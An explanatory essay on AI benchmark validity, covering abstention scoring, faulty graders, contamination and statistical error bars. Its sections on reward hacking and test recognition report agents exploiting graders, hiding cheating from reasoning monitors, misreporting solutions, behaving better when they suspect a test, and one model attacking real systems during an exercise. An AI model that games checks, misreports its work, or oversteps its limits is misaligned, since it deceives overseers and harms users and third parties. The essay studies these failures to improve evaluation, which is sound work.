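Developers could train a model after pretraining to abstain when it does not know the answer, but according to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks give them little reason to. Under the usual scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while answering "I don't know" earns 0.

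Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, in figures that Kalai and colleagues take from the GPT-5 system card.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong over attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong over not correct | 33% | 99% |

On a leaderboard of accuracy, o4-mini would rank two points higher. It also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

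Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it cannot fix a fault scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. The exception, WildBench, has a model grade each answer from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the grader to prefer a helpful answer with some invented facts to an honest "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues do not expect another hallucination test to help much, because a developer who improved on it would lose points on the many other tests that buyers compare.

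### A penalty that depends on confidence

They propose to tell the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is p − 3 × (1 − p), or 4p − 3.

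| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give a penalty of 2 for the 75% target. That penalty would put the break-even chance at two thirds instead of three quarters. Their other examples fit the formula, with a penalty of 1 for a 50% target and 9 for a 90% target.

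Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT and GRE once had them, as has India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions must state the confidence target and that established benchmarks, including programming tests, must adopt it.

Hiding the target gives models no information about when a guess is worthwhile, and makes the ranking depend on the tester's choice of target. This table applies different penalties to the approximate numbers of right and wrong AA-Omniscience answers per 100 questions, to show how much the ranking changes.

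| Model and effort setting | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable leads clearly with no penalty or with a penalty of 1, which gives the benchmark's own net score. With a penalty of 3, Fable and the two Gemini models are too close to separate, given the rounding. With a penalty of 9, Argon is first and both Claude models fall below zero, so a model that never answered would score higher than they do. The comparison is unfair to the Claude models in one respect, since they might have abstained more if the instructions had asked for 90% confidence. Testers could check this by stating explicit confidence targets in the instructions.

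Some tests now penalise hallucination. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement. But an agent that hands in nothing would also score zero, so inventing a case scores no worse than giving up unless the test gives hallucinations a negative score.

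### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models need not hallucinate, although several writers have claimed that they always will. Their proof of the minimum error rates above covers only models straight out of pretraining, which imitate the text they were trained on. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

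Such a program shows that a system can avoid hallucinating, but it is far from a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or leave out many valid ones. Their own formula similarly implies that a model that made no errors on arbitrary facts would have a large δ, so later training would have to move it away from imitating text.

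Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever be right about everything, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. They claim that a model can abstain on those questions, but this works only if the model can recognise them. DeepSeek-V3 gave dates for Kalai's birthday even when asked to answer only if it knew.

The dispute is therefore partly about what "inevitable" means. A developer can reduce the rate of false answers as far as it likes by making the model abstain more. No one has shown that a model can keep that rate close to zero and still answer most of the questions people ask. On AA-Omniscience, Argon was wrong on 2% of questions and Fable on 12%, but Fable answered 31 more questions correctly in every 100.

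### How much of the blame belongs to scoring

The claim that benchmarks perpetuate hallucination is harder to test than the mathematics. In its article on the paper, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They affect models through developers, who want high scores and may train their models with similar scoring rules. If a developer scores training questions only as right or wrong, reinforcement learning will reward lucky guesses, making them more likely, and will never reward abstaining.

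Kalai and colleagues show that this incentive exists, and the figures for o4-mini are consistent with it. But the paper reports no experiment comparing otherwise identical models, one trained with the old scoring and the other with penalties. The two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA table differ in many other ways.

Results from autumn 2026 suggest that the incentive to guess is weaker than the paper implies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 59%. Carbon had one of the lowest rates and ranked first on the Intelligence Index when it was released. Leaderboards evidently do not force developers to make models that guess, although the Intelligence Index, unlike most, rewards abstaining, which carries 5% of its weight.

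Many developers also train models on people's preferences, which may encourage guessing because people may prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, especially if they cannot check the answer. Changing the benchmarks would not remove that pressure. Even if scoring is only a minor cause, Kalai and colleagues' proposal would still be worth adopting, because buyers can learn more from scores that penalize wrong answers than from accuracy.

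### Can a model judge its own chances?

A rule that rewards answering above 75% confidence helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model rates a group of answers at 90%, but only 60% of them are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model will answer because 90% accuracy would earn an average of 0.6 points per question, but it will lose an average of 0.6 instead.

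Pretrained models can be good at such estimates. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D matched how often each was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was clearly worse. So the training that makes a model useful can damage its calibration, at least when the goal of that training is something other than predicting text. These results cover only the probabilities of single letters. A model's written statements of confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", may be better or worse calibrated.

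Evidence also suggests that models have usable information about their own errors. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research in which a model's internal network activity and its answers to questions about its certainty both helped predict whether it was right.

A model can recognize the limits of its knowledge even when it has little. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it is very small, has a hallucination rate of 8% on AA-Omniscience, far below those of Fable and Astra. That result supports the point about limits, but a model can easily achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question.

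Besides being well calibrated, a useful model has to give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe. It would answer every question at a confidence target of 50% and none at 75%.

Testers can use explicit accuracy targets to measure both properties without relying on what a model writes about itself. They can ask the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. As the target rises, the model should abstain more often, and its accuracy on the questions it still answers should meet the target. If it abstains more but its accuracy on attempted questions stays the same, it is answering fewer questions without selecting the ones it is more likely to get right.

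### Training a model to abstain

In their work on long answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for not contradicting a set of web pages. They also tested the trained model on short questions. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so this reward makes abstaining at least as good as answering, the reverse of right-or-wrong scoring. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, the trained model abstained on 55% of questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

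Out of 100 questions, the trained model attempted 45 and got about 18 right and 27 wrong. The original model, with 22% accuracy, would have got 22 right if it had attempted all 100, and fewer otherwise. Training therefore reduced the number of right answers by at most about four per 100 questions, and it made the model much better at choosing when to answer.

The larger drawback is that users got no answer to 55 questions. This is a small inconvenience for someone who can look up the fact elsewhere, and much better than a false answer. It matters more when even an uncertain answer would help, such as when someone is trying to identify a half-remembered film and would recognise the right title at once. Although the trained model abstained on more than half of the questions, its other answers were still unreliable, with 27 wrong and 18 right. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, it would score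 −9, less than the 0 it would get by abstaining on everything.

Because answering never earns more reward than abstaining, more training of this kind could also make a model abstain on questions it could answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues' penalty avoids this because a right answer earns a point and an abstention earns nothing.

Larger models can apparently guess less without giving fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate on the older version of AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. Astra still guessed wrongly on about half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

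## Faulty tests, leaked answers and cheating

A score shows ability only if the agents that passed did the task and the agents that failed could not do it. But graders accept some bad work and reject some good work, models may have seen the answers in their training data, and some agents exploit the grader instead of doing the task. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in real use.

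### Graders that accept too much

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. An exam would lack task validity if students could see the answers, even if it were marked perfectly.

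Tau-bench tests agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. When a customer wants something that the policy forbids, the agent should refuse, so the grader checks only that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes too. Such tasks made up 38% of the airline set (about 19 of 50) and 6% of the shop set (about 7 of 115). A program that returned only empty replies scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

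A capable agent would refuse most of these requests for the right reason, so not every airline score was 38 points too high. The GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing. A tester could fix the fault by requiring the agent to explain its refusal, or at least publish the do-nothing score beside the others as a baseline.

Zhu and colleagues compiled such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics chips, the grader tested programs on too few kinds of input, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues also showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, without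 completing a single task, because the benchmark did not keep it away from the grading files. They did not report that any published score had been obtained this way.

Even small faults in a test can change a ranking. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass with a wrong fix on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 26 of 500. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were incorrect.

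The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of its graders had counted a trace of an attack as a success, even if the attack hadn't worked. In trial runs, agents passed one kind of task so consistently that the researchers suspected a flaw in it, and they found an unintended shortcut. The repairs removed a 33-percentage-point overestimate of agents' performance.

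A checklist helps only with faults that someone thinks to look for. The makers of Terminal-Bench test each new task by telling an agent to cheat on it, but a task with exploitable flaws still got into version 4.0, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer peralice (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

### Tests that reject correct work

Faulty tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and by 2025, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had stopped working because the sites had changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause. Across all 369 tasks in the benchmark, the same fault could lower a score by at most 3.5 points. Using saved copies of the websites would prevent this,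 but agents would then be tested on sites that never change.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

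| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests required a function with a particular name, which the description did not give. In another, the tests covered three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but the description mentioned only one, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

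OpenAI chose to audit 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults should be most common, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

An unsuitable scaffold, a badly connected tool or too few tokens can hide a model's ability, just as a broken task can. Before its main runs, METR tries each new model on a separate set of tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It uses separate tasks because tuning the scaffold on the scored ones could inflate the result. After the main runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

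### Answers in the training data

If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks from the description alone, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 84%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. Even if all of its 25 or so failures per run were among the 82, it passed at least about 57 tasks that the reviewers had judged unfair. Some of these were probably difficult rather than impossible, and a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the project's style, but it may also have seen the answers.

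The benchmark's tasks come from 12 public software projects, and developers train language models on public code. A model that has seen a repair during pretraining can reproduce parts of it, including details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI first noticed this in its GPT-5.2 model, which solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it.

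OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or specific details of the task description word for word.

This is firm evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers, but it does not show how many points they gained. OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks. GPT-5 could also see the correct repair while it asked the questions, so it could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for that. A model that remembers a repair might also have managed the task without remembering it. Comparisons between old and new models are probably the least reliable, because newer models have had more opportunity to train on discussions of the benchmark.

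In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too. By then, leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed these more closely and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working in groups of five put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

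The faults in SWE-bench Pro distort scores in both directions. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. About another 25% has other faults, mostly strict tests or poor descriptions that count against good solutions. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could score more than about 75%, but the best score is above 80%. As with the older benchmark, models are passing tasks that experienced engineers consider unfair, and it is unclear from the score alone whether they do so by skill, luck or memory.

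New tasks are the best remedy for contamination. Corrêa and colleagues generated fresh planning problems for this reason, and experts wrote GDPval's tasks privately. But good private tasks are expensive, and outsiders cannot inspect them for the kinds of fault OpenAI found. They can also leak when testers send them to a model that runs on someone else's computers. When METR tests open models, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to keep its private tasks.

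### Reward hacking

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Reinforcement learning can teach this behavior, because a shortcut may earn the same reward as a correct solution. Reward hacking inflates benchmark scores, and a user whose agent games the tests ends up with software that does not work.

A few cheating agents can greatly inflate a group's score. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. After one agent found a weakness in the grader, the group got credit for all 34 remaining problems. The group scored 100%, but it had genuinely solved at most 37 problems, or 52%.

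METR looks for reward hacking after every evaluation. Language models and a keyword search flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. METR does not state in its account of the method how much this typically changes a model's time horizon, but the fitted curve can be used to estimate how much undetected cheating would matter. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. If undetected cheating had raised its pass rate on tasks of that length from 50% to 55%, and had raised the odds of success by the same factor at every other length, its horizon would have appeared to be about 175 minutes, or 28% longer. If the pass rate had risen to 60%, the horizon would have appeared to be 225 minutes.

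If a tester counts every cheat as a failure, the score may be too low, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. The surest way to find out is to close the loophole and run the task again.

Detection is also imperfect. Researcher Sumer Vaid wrote a program to flag cheating, and only 78% of its flags were correct in his first experiment, though later versions were right at least 99% of the time. When a grader flagged Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but a closer look showed that the code did not match the account. Reading a model's reasoning can help, but a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues found that when training penalised models for cheating that a monitor could see in their reasoning, they learned to cheat without mentioning it.

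### Cheating among agents that share their work

Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, but many companies now run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. He used programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer, so an agent can pass every test only by cheating. He instructed the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna.

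Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's graded work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Other agents' behaviour explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents with no example to copy, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The wording of a test's instructions can therefore greatly change the cheating rate, which makes rates from different testers hard to compare.

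A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The share of Luna agents that cheated rose from 44% with none to 96% with one. GPT-4.1 reacted even more strongly, with its rate rising from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In one set-up with a single cheater whose work had not been marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. Once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.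 Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

Cheating can continue beyond the first task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% versus 32%.

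Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much weaker effect. They tested 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with one scripted teammate. When the teammate said it had cheated, 66.2% of the agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when the teammate said nothing and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly.

The two designs differ in ways that could explain the gap. Vaid's agents could read a teammate's working code for the same problem. Ozer and colleagues gave each agent in a team a different problem, so agents could copy a teammate's attitude but not its solution. They also told agents that three earlier attempts had failed and drawn criticism, and most agents cheated under that pressure whatever the teammate said. Some of their models had always or never cheated in an earlier study, which left little room for a teammate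 to influence them. Vaid's 94% is therefore best understood as the cheating rate when agents can see and reuse a teammate's cheat that appears to be approved.

In one real incident, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. But according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is not yet clear how strongly cheating spreads between agents outside experiments.

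### Models that recognise a test

Alignment evaluations test a model's conduct, such as whether it cheats, lies or exceeds its permissions. The British government's AI Security Institute ran one before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, and the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

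Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test measures skill than when it measures conduct. A model that recognises a mathematical problem as a test question still has to solve it. It could fail on purpose to hide its ability, but it cannot gain an ability by noticing the test. However, a capable model can behave well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, so its good conduct in a test is poor evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect this.

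In a test by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

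Those figures show how misleading a test of conduct could become. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs when it suspects a test and in 34% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate is

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%

If Mythos 5.2 never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would cheat about four times as often there as it does in tests. The real gap is probably smaller, because considering that something might be a test is a weaker cue than being told it is one, and may not change the model's behavior.

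Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator looked inside the model's network for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge model rated whether this had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. These figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

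A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet connection on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such behaviour as a serious failure even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

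Newer models did better in this exercise, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, as could a greater tendency to notice that they are being tested.

Testers can make their tests harder for models to recognise by using ordinary work, as OpenAI did when it had Astra redo the last turn of past coding tasks. Using real systems makes a test even more convincing, but it is dangerous, as the July incident showed, and the Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Testers also rely on models to write down any suspicion that they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some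 faster than expected.

Fable 5.2's results suggest why it is useful to test for cheating on ordinary tasks too. In the environments that peralice's group built to tempt models, its cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in most of these environments. But it cheated when peralice gave it the flawed Terminal-Bench task, which nobody had designed as a trap.

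## When a difference between two models is real

Even with a fair grader, secret tasks and honest agents, a test can rank two models in the wrong order, because it contains only some of the tasks its makers could have chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. The benchmark score then estimates the score on the whole set, and the standard error is how far that estimate is typically off by chance.

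### A three-point gap on 500 tasks

Suppose model A solves 360 of 500 tasks and model B solves 375, for scores of 72% and 75%. The standard error of a share p of n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.0 points for A and 1.9 for B. If each model had attempted its own sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.0² + 1.9²), about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 3-point gap, so it would run from −2.5 to 8.5 points. Because that range includes zero, the scores would not establish which model is better.

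In fact both models attempted the same 500 tasks, so a tester can compare them task by task.

| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 345 | 15 |
| A failed | 30 | 110 |

The models had the same result on 455 tasks, which give no reason to prefer either. To measure the gap, count each task as +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 15/500, the same 3 points as before, but its standard error is

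√((45/500 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 1.3 points

The interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. Treating the 45 disagreements as coin tosses gives a similar result. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur about 4% of the time.

Pairing helps because an unusually hard sample of tasks lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared error. It helps more when the two models tend to fail the same tasks. If the higher-scoring model had solved 80 tasks that the other failed, and failed 65 that the other solved, the totals would still be 375 and 360, but the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points and the interval would include zero. Readers cannot distinguish these cases using only the totals, so Miller recommends also publishing the paired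 difference and its standard error.

Counting wins across benchmarks can also mislead. In Miller's invented example, a model called Galleon beats one called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one test and loses by about 3 points on two others. Only Galleon's win is statistically significant, because the two tests it lost are much less precise.

### Related tasks, repeated runs and small tests

These formulas assume the tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related ones. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all the questions about it wrong. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when accounting for the groups.

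The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. If the tasks in the example were grouped like that, B's lead might come mostly from one project that happened to suit it. The standard error would only have to rise from 1.3 to a little over 1.5 points for the interval to include zero.

Repeating each task reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in the choice of tasks, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks are not equivalent to one attempt at each of 500. Miller works out a case where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. In that case, averaging K runs per task multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/K)/3 compared with a single run. Four runs halve the variance, but even an unlimited number would leave a third of it.

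Testers could make a model always choose its most likely token, so that every run gives the same answer. Miller advises against this, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the score less precise. The model may then always get right a question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to get right 40% of the time.

Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, the same mathematics shows that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks with five attempts at each, and under Miller's assumptions about difficulty and agreement it could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on that benchmark in October, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The benchmark may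 be more precise than this estimate if the same tasks are hard for both models.

Comparing two models on many benchmarks also raises the chance of a false positive. If a new model is no better than the old one and a developer compares them on 17 independent benchmarks, there is about a 35% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain.

### Effort, tools and cost

A gap too large for chance may still come from something other than the models, such as their effort settings. GPT-5.2's score on DeepPlanning differed roughly tenfold between settings. But more effort does not always raise the score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3 points higher on the firm's Coding Agent Index at the xhigh setting than at max. It was one point ahead of Astra at xhigh and two points behind at max, so the order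 of the two models depended on the setting. When GPT-6 Sol was run at max, GPT-6.1 Sol beat it by 6 points at xhigh and by 3 at max.

The firm also publishes the cost of running each model on its Intelligence Index. The table shows the results at max effort.

| Model | Index points relative to Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −5 | $1.05 |
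| GPT-5.6 Sol | −6 | $1.99 |

For most buyers, the difference between $0.72 and $3.26 matters more than one point on the index. But cost depends partly on the price per token. GPT-6 Sol cost 47% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI had cut the price per token by exactly half. The price cut alone accounts for the saving. GPT-6.1 Sol used 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol but was cheaper to run, partly because OpenAI had halved the charge for text that the model rereads from its cache. Comparing models at equal cost is useful for buyers, but using equal numbers of tokens instead comes closer to comparing the models themselves.

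Models with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* reports that Gemini 4 Argon led its index in early October with 68.90% at $15.68 per test, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.97% at $32.14. The two-point lead might disappear on a new sample of tasks, but Argon would almost certainly still be much cheaper at those prices.

Scaffolds and tools can also change how models rank, as the results for the two Gemini models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 showed. To measure the effect of one component, a tester has to hold everything else constant. Vals AI's Web Search Index, for example, keeps the model and scaffold the same and changes only the search tool. Most comparisons of models need to keep the scaffold and tools the same and change only the model.

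Answer length can also affect the gap between two models' scores. On HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, longer answers have more opportunities to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Before the adjustment, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 50.9, a gap of 1.2 points. Sol's answers were about a fifth shorter, so the adjustment widened the gap to 3.6 points. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores, but it accounts for two thirds of the reported gain.

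Giving every model the same token limit is one way to make a comparison fair, but a limit that suits one model may cut off another. Testers can instead run each model at several effort settings and plot score against cost. A model whose curve is higher everywhere is the better choice at any budget, but if the curves cross, the better choice depends on the budget.

### The factuality claim for GPT-6 Sol and Luna

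OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the areas in which the two models benefit from the advances behind Astra. At the launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged an error. That could be a large improvement or a very small one, depending on how many mistakes the predecessor made. OpenAI's August document on GPT-5.6 explains how the company tested factuality a few weeks earlier, and it can help readers see what to ask about the newer result.

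The size of a model's measured gain depends on the questions used. In August, OpenAI compared two models with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: conversations that depended heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three. GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two. OpenAI's announcement to ChatGPT users quoted the results for the medical, legal and financial questions, where Luna gave 62% fewer faulty responses and Sol gave 68% fewer.

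A test made up of questions that earlier models got wrong can favour a new model even if it is no more accurate. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, including four that both get wrong. On the older model's ten failures, the newer model gets four wrong, or 60% fewer, although their overall accuracy is equal. The bias is weaker if the flagged errors came from several older models, as they may have in OpenAI's set. Such a set is still useful for checking whether known failures have gone away. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, again has a section on cases flagged by users.

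A comparison of mistakes also depends on how they are counted. OpenAI's August tests measured both the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one false claim. A model could nearly halve the second rate by writing half as much. If 1% of claims are false, cutting a response from 20 claims to 10 lowers its chance of containing an error from 18% to 10%.

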